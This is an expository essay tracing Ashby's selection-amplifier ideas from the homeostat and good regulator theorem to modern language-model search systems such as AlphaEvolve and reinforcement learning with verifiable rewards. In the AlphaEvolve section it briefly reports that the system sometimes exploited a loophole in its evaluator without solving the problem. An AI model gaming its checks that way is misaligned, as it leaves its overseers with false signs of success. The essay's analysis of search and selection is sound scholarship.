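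Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, make the first criticism and credit earlier blog posts by John Baez and John Wentworth. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) objects that the theorem relies on premises very unlikely to hold in real settings. One demanding premise is that the regulator can match its response to the exact state of the system, whereas animals and robots usually see only part of their surroundings. Researchers still use the slogan. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, take it to mean that a good regulator must contain a good approximation of its system, and build on it to discuss world models for AI.

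Researchers have tried several times to prove a stronger theorem. In the 1970s the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed the internal model principle. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarizes it, a controller can regulate perfectly against a whole class of signals only if it embeds a copy of the process that generates them. The paper offers its own version, in which the world and the regulator are two deterministic programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps.

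Virgo and colleagues redefine "model". They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside it. Suppose a heater has to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. Once the system has settled, the heater is on only when the room is below 22 degrees and off only when it is above. An observer can then treat "on" as a belief that the room is in the lower range and "off" as a belief that it is in the upper one. When the thermometer reading switches the heater, the belief changes as a careful reasoner's would. They prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator this way, even one that senses only part of its environment.

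Because this result is so general, the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can give it only one belief, which never changes. A detective has a more substantial model, with beliefs that change as clues eliminate suspects. Conant and Ashby had concluded that a designer should always start by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues reject that advice because of cases like the doorstop. These theorems alone therefore don't justify certainty about models in brains.

 

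### A physical limit on processing

Ashby's claim applies to information processed as well as received, and physics limits both. In the 1960s the mathematician and biophysicist Hans Bremermann argued from quantum theory and the equivalence of mass and energy that a gram of matter can process at most about 10⁴⁷ bits a second. Ashby discussed this limit in a 1968 paper, *Some Consequences of Bremermann's Limit for Information Processing Systems*, which Conant (1981) placed in a chapter on informational limits in *Mechanisms of Intelligence*.

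Under this limit, a computer with the mass of the earth, running for the earth's whole history, could process about 10⁹² bits. If a regulator faces 400 disturbances, each of which may be present or absent, they can occur in 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹²⁰. Even that computer could not have examined every combination to find the best response to each. Observing which disturbances are present takes only 400 bits, so the regulator can easily receive the information it needs but would struggle to work out what to do with it.

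A designer can avoid exhaustive search by finding constraints in the problem. If each disturbance has its own remedy and the remedies don't interfere with one another, the designer has to consider only 800 cases, two for each of the 400 disturbances. Problems of quite ordinary size can therefore be solvable even when Bremermann's limit rules out searching them exhaustively.

### What the designer need not know

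None of these limits refers to the designer's knowledge of the particular case. The information in Touchette and Lloyd's bound is what the controller has learned about the system. Suppose an engineer builds the coin-turning machine with a perfect sensor and leaves it with a thousand tossed coins. The machine takes in 1,000 bits and turns every coin to heads. The engineer never saw the coins, and the rule "turn over the tails" is only a few words long.

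If someone covers the sensor, the machine will average 500 heads however cleverly the engineer programs it, because it has no information on which to base its choices. With the sensor uncovered, it can make correct choices that the engineer could not have made in advance. Ashby's plan for amplifying selection depends on this. The engineer still has to supply the sensor, the rule and the preference for heads.

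## How a small selection can produce a larger one

A sceptic may say that an engineer who supplies the sensor, the rule and the goal has supplied everything. Ashby expected this objection to his amplifier and thought it plausible enough to need a careful answer. On this view, the device can select only what its designer made it select, so it can do no more than the designer could. If that is right, machines can save us trouble but can never solve a problem that is beyond us.

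Ashby wanted such machines because he saw no other source of help. In the 1956 paper that Conant reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, he wrote that when a problem is too hard, we instinctively look for a Napoleon or an Archimedes. But intelligence tests had found few people with IQs above 150 and nobody above 200. (This proves less than he thought, because IQ scores reflect a person's standing among other people, so a score of 200 would be extremely rare however clever everyone was.) He compared us to Romans who hoped to breed stronger slaves when they needed a steam engine. A modern workman has a thousand horsepower available, though his own muscles provide only about a tenth of one. Ashby said an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million.

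### The stoker and the sieve

A stoker who shovels coal into a furnace keeps every wheel in a factory turning. Ashby imagined medieval engineers, who understood levers, cogs and pulleys, arguing that no machine could amplify a man's power, because a machine worked by a man can never give out more work than he puts in. The stoker breaks no law of physics, because two separate lots of energy are involved and each is conserved. He supplies the energy to lift the coal, and the burning coal supplies the energy to boil the water and turn the wheels. The second amount can be much larger than the first. Lifting a kilogram of coal by a metre takes about 10 joules, while burning it releases something like 25 million.

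Ashby proposed to amplify selection in the same way, by having the designer make a small selection that brings into action whatever will do the main selecting. A gardener who owns several sieves picks the one with the right mesh, and the sieve then separates the stones from the soil. The directors of a large firm appoint a personnel manager, who then chooses the staff. If they pick the manager from eight candidates, they make a 3-bit selection. If the manager then fills 50 jobs from 20 applicants each, that selection is 50 × log₂20, or about 216 bits. Ashby also counted the telephone call as amplification, since his 1-bit choice of Green over Brown led to his secretary's 15.6-bit selection from the directory.

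Ashby had addressed the same objection four years earlier in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?*, where he connected it with theology because the Argument from Design for the existence of God relies on it too. In *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Conant reads Ashby's answer as implying that a machine's true designer is the combination of its builder and the environment that sends it information.

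Suppose a weak chess player builds a machine that varies its style of play from game to game and keeps the variations that win. He has to know the rules and recognize checkmate, but he doesn't need to know any good strategy. Each game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so its result can carry up to log₂3, or about 1.6 bits. A thousand games can therefore give the machine up to about 1,600 bits about what works, none of which came from him. The index to Ashby's journal at ashby.info lists both chess and evolution under "information amplifier", near a note that eliminating wrong moves at chess may eliminate too much. This machine could likewise drop a good style of play after one unlucky loss.

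Conant added that by the time he was editing the book, a computer program had beaten the world backgammon champion. So the conclusion of the designer objection was already false, at least for games, which left the question of where the argument goes wrong.

### Selection by equilibrium

A sieve selects by the size of its holes, but not every problem can be solved with a sieve. Ashby's general method uses two systems that affect each other. The pair can stay permanently in one state only if each system can stay there under the conditions the other creates. Ashby described this as each system having a power of veto over the other's resting states.

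To use this fact, the designer takes a system X in which a certain condition is wanted and builds a second system S as the selector. One channel carries information from X to S, and another lets S change X. The designer builds S so that it can come to rest if and only if the information from X shows that the condition holds. As long as the condition fails, S keeps changing and keeps altering X. When the condition holds and X is at rest, S stops and leaves X as it is.

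A telephone exchange of the 1950s worked much like this, as Ashby explained in the *Introduction*. A switch tried each line in turn, moved on if it was engaged, and stopped at the first free one. The designer could not have known in advance which lines would be free, and did not need to. If one line in a hundred was free, the switch used signals from the lines to make a selection of log₂100, or about 6.6, bits.

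The exchange ran through its lines in a fixed order. For harder problems, Ashby connected S to a source of random variation, such as a noisy vacuum tube, so that S would never run out of new things to try. S passes this variation on to X while the condition fails and blocks it when the condition holds.

Ashby compared this arrangement to raising ore from the bottom of a mine. An engineer finds a system that will run from one state to another by the laws of nature, attaches it to the ore so that the ore is down in the system's first state and up in its last, and lets it go. The designer of an amplifier similarly relies on the tendency of systems to settle, and arranges for the system to stay unsettled until the problem is solved and then settle.

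Ashby stated the principle as a theorem: if the process reaches a limit, the limit satisfies the criterion. The proof is short. At a limit, S stays the same whatever the random source does. But the designer has built S so that it always changes when the signal from X is "criterion not met", so the signal must be "criterion met".

Ashby's wording requires only that the states of X reach a limit, but his proof also assumes that S has come to rest, and this assumption is necessary. Suppose X includes a needle that should point to zero but has jammed at five. X has then reached a limit, but the wrong one, and S keeps trying new settings forever.

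The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will stop. If none of the available settings meets the criterion, it never will. If some setting does, and keeps a fair chance of coming up, the machine will find it eventually, but the theorem puts no bound on how long that may take. It guarantees only that the machine will not stop on a wrong answer, and even this requires a working sensor, because S responds only to the signal it receives. If the signal wrongly indicates success, S will stop too soon.

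### The homeostat

Ashby had already built a machine of this kind, the homeostat. Asaro dates it to 1947 and describes it as four interconnected units that searched for a pattern of electrical currents that would resist outside disturbances. Each unit had a needle, and the currents from all four units affected every needle, so moving one disturbed the rest. The criterion was that all four needles be stable at the centre, not just passing through it.

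The homeostat worked on two levels. If the settings inside the boxes were suitable, the currents returned a displaced needle to the centre while the settings stayed the same. Otherwise, the currents drove the needles away, which triggered the selector to keep changing the settings until the needles were stable. A bystander could set the connections however he liked, and the machine would search for new settings that compensated for his changes.

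Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, without working out which would bring the needles back after a given interference. If exactly one combination succeeds, finding it takes log₂300,000, or 18.2 bits. That is the largest selection the homeostat could make in one search, and it would often make a much smaller one. If 3,000 of the combinations would work, or one in every 100, finding one of them takes only log₂100, or 6.6 bits.

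Asaro thought that the homeostat's model of goal-directed search had become central to artificial intelligence. In *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Conant similarly said that the field very commonly used the basic process Ashby had outlined. Both are right if they mean producing candidates and testing them against a goal. Few AI programs have worked by waiting for a set of needles to settle, but a program that loops until a test succeeds does something very similar. In a lecture on Ashby's theory of adaptation, Di Paolo (2006) said the theory was fairly abstract and left many details unfilled, but was thoroughly relevant today.

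### Supplementation and magnification

The law of requisite variety, by which the variety of a regulator's responses limits what it can achieve, seems to rule out amplification. A regulator with only four responses can't produce a fifth. In the last two chapters of the *Introduction*, Ashby accepted that the law forbids any direct magnification of regulation, just as the conservation of energy forbids any direct magnification of power. But he wrote that it doesn't forbid supplementation, which means adding something from another source.

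Most things that people call amplifiers work by supplementation, meaning that they add power from another source. When a crane driver moves a handle, all the work of his arm goes into the switchgear, and the power that lifts the load comes from elsewhere. Ashby's basic example of an amplifier was a boy who can lift big weights because his father lifts them for him. Ashby thought that the designer of a crane, who has to account for all the power, is right to find no amplification in it, and that the man who has to load a ship is also right to find the amplification very real.

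People often supplement their own selections with selections from another source. A husband decides that the new car must cost less than £1,000 and leaves the rest of the decision to his wife. She reduces the choice to two models and tosses a coin. A Roman general made most of his plans himself and left the rest to the flight of the next flock of birds. The bits from each source add up as they did for the playing card, whether the source is a person, a coin or a flock of birds.

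Ashby used a thermostat as a numerical example. Someone has to correct the temperature of a water bath 100 times a day for a year, each time deciding whether to raise or lower it. That makes 36,500 selections of one bit each. If building a thermostat to do this takes a selection of 1,000 bits, that selection has been amplified about 36 times. The factor depends on how long the thermostat lasts. It is only 1 after ten days, when the thermostat has made 1,000 corrections, but would be 365 after ten years.

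In another of Ashby's examples, twenty men have to keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They can't keep up with the weather by hand, but they may succeed if they become mechanics and maintain 2,000 air conditioners. Ashby said that some of the supplementation came from the people who designed and built the machines and some from the rooms. Each room's temperature acts directly on its air conditioner, so no mechanic needs to know what it is.

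Ashby thought that animals had long used this method. Genes can specify a response directly, as they do for a reflex, or they can build a regulator that then builds a better one. In mammals, he suggested, the genes set up some basic regulators before birth, and these gradually shape the cortex according to what happens to the animal. The adult can then cope with more than its genes could have specified. Modern figures make this more plausible. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth at most 2 bits, while an adult brain has about a hundred trillion connections, so the genes can't list the connections one by one. The figures don't establish how much of the wiring comes from experience, because a short rule can also lay down many connections.

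Not all development fits this account. The Bactra Review's *The Self-Made Tapestry*, a review of a book on how patterns form in nature, praises Ashby's work but points out that he was trying to show that homeostasis and trial-and-error learning are the same thing. That idea can't explain how an embryo takes shape, because the embryo forms correctly the first time. This is a fair limit on the theory, though Ashby partly allowed for it by counting no amplification when genes specify a regulator directly.

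### Does anything really grow?

The size of a selection depends on what else the selector might have picked, unlike the energy in a lump of coal, which is the same whatever else might have been in the furnace. Changing the set of alternatives between one stage and the next can therefore make a selection appear amplified, as happens in the telephone example.

Suppose we measure both selections against the 50,000 numbers in the directory. Ashby knows only two plumbers, Brown and Green, so he has narrowed the numbers to two before he decides. That is a selection of log₂25,000, or 14.6 bits. Choosing Green adds 1 bit, for a total of 15.6 bits, the same as the secretary's selection, so the selection has not grown. Ashby got 1 bit for his choice and 15.6 for hers because he measured his against two plumbers and hers against the whole directory.

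The secretary's side of the call leads to the same conclusion. She finds the right entry because she hears the name "Green", which carries 15.6 bits for someone who has no idea whom her employer wants to call. If he had sent her only 1 bit, perhaps by ringing a bell once for Brown and twice for Green, she would have had to know beforehand which two plumbers he had in mind. She does supply Green's number, which he lacked, but she gets it from the directory, where the publisher had already put a number beside every name.

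The sieve, however, still makes all 10,000 bits of selection on 10,000 lumps when we hold the reference set fixed throughout. The gardener who chose the mesh didn't know whether the next lump would be a stone, but if a particular lump of soil had been a stone instead, the sieve would have caught it without any further decision from him. By contrast, if Brown had been the better plumber, the secretary would still have rung Green. So we can test a claim of amplification by asking whether the result would have been different, and still right, if facts unknown to the designer had been different.

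Put as a rule, and counting everything on one reference set,

bits selected ≤ bits supplied by the designer + bits received from elsewhere

Amplification is genuine when the last term makes the total larger than the designer's share. Ashby had supplied all the bits needed to single out Green in the telephone call, whereas nearly all the bits in the sieve come from the lumps.

The homeostat's extra bits come from its trials. If a small version has eight settings, only one of which works, it might try them in turn and succeed with the third. Rejecting the first setting leaves seven of the eight possibilities, which is a selection of log₂(8/7), or 0.19 bits. Rejecting the second adds log₂(7/6), or 0.22 bits, and the success picks one of the remaining six, which adds 2.58 bits. The total is 3 bits, the amount needed to choose one setting from eight. A machine that keeps no record of its failures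 gets all 3 bits from the final success. Either way, the information, which the designer never had, comes from what the needles do when the machine tries a setting.

The environment is a more important source of the extra bits than randomness is, although Ashby's 1956 paper encouraged the opposite view. In it, he wrote that a critic might trace all the variation in the trials back to S, and so to the designer, and he answered that the designer could connect S to a noisy vacuum tube. According to Goldstein, in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby believed that the homeostat's adaptive novelty came purely from this kind of randomization. In the *Introduction*, however, Ashby named both random sources and the environment. Random variation provides candidates to test but no information about which of them is right. The homeostat will therefore still find a setting that works if we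 replace the random numbers with a list of the same settings in any fixed order, but it will do no better than chance if we cut the channel from the needles to the selector, however good the random source is.

So the stoker has a real counterpart in the homeostat, and the coal corresponds to the results of the trials. But the analogy is weaker than it looks, because coal can drive any machinery, whereas information about which setting centres the needles is useless for any other problem. While a factory owner can buy more coal, a designer has to find an environment that shows, after each trial, whether this particular problem has been solved.

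Ashby's accounts also leave out some of the selection involved. In one example, someone whose apparatus suffers from fluctuations in the mains voltage looks through a catalogue offering a television set, a mains stabiliser and a frequency changer, and picks the stabiliser. This is a selection of 1.6 bits, and the stabiliser then handles hundreds of fluctuations a second correctly for as long as it lasts. Ashby admitted that the buyer depends blatantly on the manufacturer, but said that a crane driver depends just as much on his power supply. This is true, but to measure what people and machines have achieved between them, we have to count the manufacturer's selections as well as the buyer's.

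The same applies to the homeostat. Ashby gave no figure for the selection that went into designing it, but it has four units with their wiring and a selector, so it can hardly have taken less than a thermostat. If we borrow his figure of 1,000 bits for the thermostat, the homeostat, which selects at most 18.2 bits per search, would need at least 55 searches to select more than its designer did. The theorem does not cover this comparison. Whether a selection amplifier amplifies depends on how much work we give it, and one built to solve a single problem may never select as much as its designer did.

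A harder case for Ashby's account is a machine that receives nothing from outside. Suppose our weak chess player's machine plays only against itself. The designer supplied the rules of chess, which determine which positions are won. In Shannon's terms, the games then add no information about chess, since anything one could learn about it from them already follows from what the designer put in. Yet the machine may end up playing far better than he does. It would be perverse to say that it has amplified nothing, because he could not have found the moves himself.

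It is better to let the reference set depend on what a person can work out. If someone can't calculate the outcome of a line of play, every outcome is still open to them, and a trial game narrows the possibilities much as an experiment would. The machine then still amplifies selection, but the amount depends on how much the person can calculate, so a designer who could see further ahead would get less amplification from the same machine. It also means that the bits "received from elsewhere" sometimes come from processing alone. Conant went further, saying that we obtain selection-amplification whenever we write a program to do the selecting for us. That is too broad, because it would include the chess program whose author has listed all the good moves.

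### The criterion stays with the designer

Asaro (2008) traces Ashby's philosophy in *From Mechanisms of Adaptation to Intelligence Amplifiers*. Ashby's 1956 amplifier is essentially a homeostat connected to a harder problem, and both machines need somebody to decide what counts as success.

The homeostat succeeded when it centred its needles, and Ashby then called it adapted. (The Bactra Review's critic thought his definition of adaptation "more than a little Pickwickian", meaning an odd use of the word.) With a slightly different selector, the machine would have searched just as persistently for settings that held the needles at the far left. However many trials it runs, it can learn only which settings centre the needles, not whether the needles ought to be centred.

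Krippendorff's entry on Principia Cybernetica Web makes the same distinction. He described a typical amplifier as one system that generates possible courses of action and another that selects among them, with information circulating between the two until the choice meets a criterion. The designer need not know all the alternatives, but the criterion comes from outside the amplifier. The amplifier therefore increases the amount of selection people can do with a criterion they already have.

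The personnel manager is an exception. The directors may tell him to hire good people, but he has his own idea of what a good employee is, and after a few years the staff will reflect his idea as well as theirs. The directors have delegated part of the criterion along with the search, perhaps without noticing. A gardener doesn't run this risk with a sieve, because only the size of the mesh determines what passes through. But if he picks the wrong sieve, all 10,000 lumps will be sorted at the wrong size.

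## How long the search takes, and what AI changes

Ashby had proved that his amplifier would not stop on a wrong answer, but not that it would stop within a human lifetime. He considered this the most important objection and gave it the whole second half of his 1956 paper in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*.

Searching can take impossibly long when an answer has many parts. An economic plan, for example, must specify the ratio of coal to oil, the investment in heavy industry, the gap between skilled and unskilled wages, and much else. If a plan has n components and each can take k values, there are kⁿ possible plans. Ashby's example has 1,000 components with 100 values each, which gives 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, plans. Testing one a second would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years. A device that tested a million every microsecond would still need about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years, which Ashby rightly called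 "practically no change at all".

His other example contains a mistake. He imagined a chessboard with ten men on each side and six possible moves for each man, and estimated that a machine checking a million possibilities a second would take nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for both players. He got this figure by letting all ten men move at once, which gives 6¹⁰ possibilities per turn. Chess players move one man at a time, so there are only 60 possibilities per turn and 60⁴, or about 13 million, over the four turns, which the machine would check in 13 seconds.

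Ashby contrasted these alarming figures with a much lower one. Suppose someone who knows the right plan will answer yes-or-no questions about it. If each answer halves the remaining plans, about 6,644 questions (log₂10²⁰⁰⁰) are enough to find the right one, which is also the number of binary digits needed to write it down. At one question a second, this would take less than two hours. But it only works if the informant can say whether the right plan is in the first half of the list. A planner who can only try a plan and see whether it works learns far less from each trial.

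### Four ways to shorten a search

Ashby thought that most real searches fall well short of the exponential figure, and he gave four reasons.

People can search a model instead of the real thing. Leverrier and Adams found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, while a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. The method is worthwhile if translating the problem into the model, searching there and translating the answer back together take less time than searching directly. However, a model that only makes each trial faster helps Ashby's planner no more than the device that tests a million plans every microsecond.

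Constraints reduce the number of trials. Four loose chair legs have 24 degrees of freedom, but the legs of an actual chair have only six because they move together. In the planning example, each equation that fixes one component in terms of the others divides the number of plans by 100. Continuity is another constraint. If small changes to a plan have small effects, the planner can sample a few settings and move towards the better ones. Ashby said aircraft designers can usually work this way, but find it harder near certain critical speeds, where the air's behaviour changes abruptly.

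Prior knowledge also shortens the search. Ashby imagined 144 squares, of which 40 are acceptable. If the 40 lie at random, a searcher needs about 144/40 = 3.6 trials on average. Now suppose the board has nine blocks of 16 squares, five of them chequered like a chessboard and four with no acceptable squares. (This layout reproduces Ashby's figures.) A searcher who knows the pattern and finds two adjacent squares unacceptable must be in an empty block, so he jumps four squares into a chequered one and succeeds on his first or second try there. He needs 1.5 trials on average if he starts in a chequered block and 3.5 if he starts in an empty one, which gives 5/9 × 1.5 + 4/9 × 3.5, or about 2.4. Believing in the pattern would gain him nothing if the acceptable squares really lay at random.

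Ashby considered the last method, selection by components, the most powerful. If the planner can find the right value of each component separately, the number of trials falls from kⁿ to k × n. Instead of testing 10²⁰⁰⁰ plans, the planner runs 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day at one a second.

A bicycle lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, a thief can solve the dials one at a time and needs at most 40 tries. An ordinary lock gives him no information until every dial is right. Ashby's amplifier resembles the ordinary lock because its selector receives only "criterion met" or "criterion not met". To use Ashby's best shortcut, the amplifier's designer would have to supply a test that grades an answer part by part.

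It is unclear how many problems allow this. Ashby argued that social and economic systems often consist of parts that work independently, at least for a while, because many variables stay constant for long periods. He also cited Shannon's work on telephone relays. Building every conceivable switching circuit would take an absurd number of relay contacts, but the circuits engineers want have hidden simplicities. Ashby admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately. Even in his own example, more heavy industry requires more coal and more skilled workers, so the planner can't settle the three figures one at a time. He concluded only that the exponential figure is not enough to discredit his method, which is correct, since the figure describes the worst case.

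### Easy to check, hard to find

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, later made Ashby's worry precise. Suppose a haulier has 60 parcels and wants to know whether any selection of them weighs exactly ten tonnes. Anyone can check a proposed selection by adding up the weights. But there are 2⁶⁰ selections, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 36,000 years.

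The haulier can search faster by dividing the parcels into two groups of 30, listing the total weight of every selection from each group, sorting the lists, and looking for two totals, one from each list, that add up to ten tonnes. This requires calculating about two billion totals, which takes 36 minutes at the same speed, not counting the sorting and matching. The time still grows exponentially, but ten more parcels multiply it by 32, compared with 1,024 for the exhaustive search.

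P is the class of problems that some method can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked that quickly. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that some problems in NP are so general that a fast method for any one of them would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. The parcel problem is one of these general problems. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, though most computer scientists expect that none does. The logician Kurt Gödel had raised much the same question in 1956, the year of Ashby's paper, when he asked John von Neumann in a letter how quickly a machine could find a proof of a given length.

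Ashby's amplifier needs a selector that recognizes success, so it suits problems whose answers are easy to check. Whether all such problems can be solved quickly is the P versus NP question. If P and NP differ, then for some of these problems no machine can always find the answer quickly. But that limit concerns the worst case, and programs now routinely solve scheduling and circuit-design problems with enormous numbers of variables.

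For some problems, even checking a proposed solution is hard. Nobody can test an economic plan by arithmetic, and trying it on a real economy takes years. Economic planning, the application Ashby cared about most, is therefore one of the least suitable for his method.

### A generator that has already learned

A large language model is a far better generator than Ashby's noisy vacuum tube. It is a program with a huge number of adjustable values, which engineers train on an enormous quantity of text. For each passage, the program assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the values to make the one that actually came next more probable. To write an answer, the trained model draws one fragment after another at random according to these probabilities. Its output therefore varies, as the vacuum tube's did, and the same question can produce different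 answers, but sensible answers come up much more often.

Suppose a programming problem has a correct solution 300 characters long. A keyboard offers about 95 characters, so random typing would produce this solution once in 95³⁰⁰ attempts, and picking it out would take 1,971 bits of selection. Other correct solutions exist, but even if there were 2⁵⁰⁰ of that length, finding one would still take 1,471 bits. If a trained model gets the problem right once in 10,000 attempts, training has already supplied almost all of that selection, and picking out a correct answer takes only log₂10,000, or 13.3, more bits.

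Most of that selection originally came from people. The programmers and mathematicians whose work is in the training text had thrown away most of their false starts before anyone else saw the results. This is Ashby's shortcut of using prior knowledge, on a scale probably larger than he imagined. The remaining question is how hard the last 13 bits are to find.

### When one attempt in many is right

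If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one correct answer. Researchers call the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts "pass@k", or coverage.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, using up to 10,000 attempts per problem. One set consisted of real faults in published software, where the software's own tests could select a successful repair. A model that fixed 15.9% of these faults with one attempt at each fixed 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time, which used stronger models, fixed 43%.

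The results were very different when no automatic test was available. On 128 mathematics problems, a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems within 100 attempts and to 98.44% within 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried ordinary methods of choosing one answer from these attempts, such as taking the most common answer or the one that scored highest with a reward model, a second program trained to grade answers. Over the same range, the share of problems answered correctly with the best of these methods rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, so even with 10,000 attempts it missed the correct answer on more than half of the problems, though the model had produced one for nearly all of them.

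Majority voting fails here because the most common answer can be wrong. If 1% of a model's attempts are right and 20% agree on the same wrong answer, the wrong answer wins however many attempts there are. The researchers also read 105 of the model's solutions that reached correct answers to easier, grade-school problems, and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. The correct answers were therefore not just lucky guesses, and a better selector could have used the reasoning to help identify them.

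This is strong evidence for Ashby's view that selecting is the hard part, though it comes from models that were weak by today's standards. In the same experiments, generation failed for Pythia, a family of older models that had probably seen less code in training. They solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts, so no selector could have helped them.

A search can still choose badly if it scores candidates unreliably. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied automatic searches for "scaffolds", programs that call a language model several times and combine its answers. The searches ran each scaffold only three times on a set of competition mathematics problems. Because scores varied a lot between runs, the searches tended to pick scaffolds that had been lucky, and the winners' scores fell when the researchers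 tested them ten times. On fresh problems, every chosen scaffold did worse than a plain majority vote. Generating more candidates doesn't fix this, because it also gives more of them a chance to score well by luck.

### AlphaEvolve

A system that combines a language model with a reliable automatic test comes close to the machine Ashby described. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). The user supplies a rough starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. AlphaEvolve puts some earlier programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a language model for improvements. It then runs and scores the altered program, and stores promising results for use in later prompts. Using earlier results in this way is an advance on the homeostat, which picked its settings at random regardless of what had failed before.

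In the most striking result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method was the first improvement in 56 years among those that also extend to larger matrices, by treating blocks of numbers as single entries.

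Such a method consists of 48 products with 48 coefficients each, so there are 2,304 coefficients to choose. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁰⁹⁹ possibilities, a number on the scale of Ashby's planning example. Yet a computer can check a proposed method in well under a second.

AlphaEvolve avoided a blind search by using several of Ashby's shortcuts. The starting program adjusted the coefficients gradually to reduce the error, which exploits continuity, and the language model used its prior knowledge to improve that program through 15 rounds of changes. For another task, assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, the evaluator tested candidates in a simulator, which is Ashby's method of models. According to Novikov and colleagues, the resulting rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity that would otherwise be wasted.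 Outsiders can't verify this figure, though they can check the matrix method.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on over 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. Many of the improvements were small. For example, the record for how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions rose from 592 to 593.

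AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of samples from small language models, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands from stronger ones. A thousandfold reduction in samples corresponds to about 10 bits of selection. Some of the reduction comes from giving the model more feedback, so better training doesn't explain all of it. Either way, less selection is needed because the candidates are better.

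In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. They mostly asked it to write programs that search for a solution, and scored each program by the best solution it found in a fixed time. One slow call to a language model could then start a fast search through millions of candidates. Selection happens in two stages here, as it does when a gardener chooses a sieve, but a machine now makes the first choice too.

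They also learned how much depends on the evaluator. In one problem, the aim was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The obvious score is the number that touch, but a score based on the distances between them led to faster and better results. Like the clicks of the bicycle lock, the distances show that an arrangement is getting closer to a solution before any more cylinders touch. Sometimes AlphaEvolve exploited a loophole in the evaluator without solving the problem.

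Georgiev and colleagues judged that AlphaEvolve was best at finding the right combination of standard ideas, and probably the wrong tool where progress needs a new insight. Combining standard ideas can still achieve a lot. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) used the system to help establish limits on search, by improving results about how hard certain problems are to solve even approximately.

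AlphaEvolve's loop may matter less than its evaluator. Gideoni and colleagues compared a similar public system, ShinkaEvolve, with two very simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, spending $20 per problem on each method. The first asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second showed the model a random handful of earlier programs that had run successfully, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Both simple methods fell short of AlphaEvolve on the problem of arranging spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, placing 438 spheres to AlphaEvolve's 593. But AlphaEvolve probably used a much larger budget, and ShinkaEvolve placed only 402.

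### Does training add solutions or select them?

Engineers can also use a selector's judgments to train the generator. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem several times, an automatic checker marks the final answers right or wrong, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely. This training has made models much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it enables a model to find new solutions or only makes it better at producing ones it could already reach.

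Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. The trained models were more likely to be right on the first attempt, but the original (base) models solved more problems when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a large base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, first-attempt success rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

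An example shows how both things can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems once in 200 attempts. Training raises its success rate on the first problem to one in two, but lowers it on the second to one in 100,000. Average first-attempt success rises from 0.5% to 25%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model has a 72% chance of solving each one. The trained model will almost certainly solve the first and fail the second, so its average chance is about 50%.

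Yue and colleagues concluded that the training selects among lines of reasoning the base model already has. On one set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly everything the trained model could. They found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked answers, did extend the range of problems it could solve. This fits the idea that selection needs information, because a worked answer contains far more information than a mark of right or wrong. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports the same pattern in two smaller models.

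One reply is that some of the base models' late successes were lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By this measure, the trained model did better than the base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had looked for lucky guesses and found few, but they read solutions to only a few dozen problems. However, they found the same crossover in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by luck, so guessing can't be the whole explanation.

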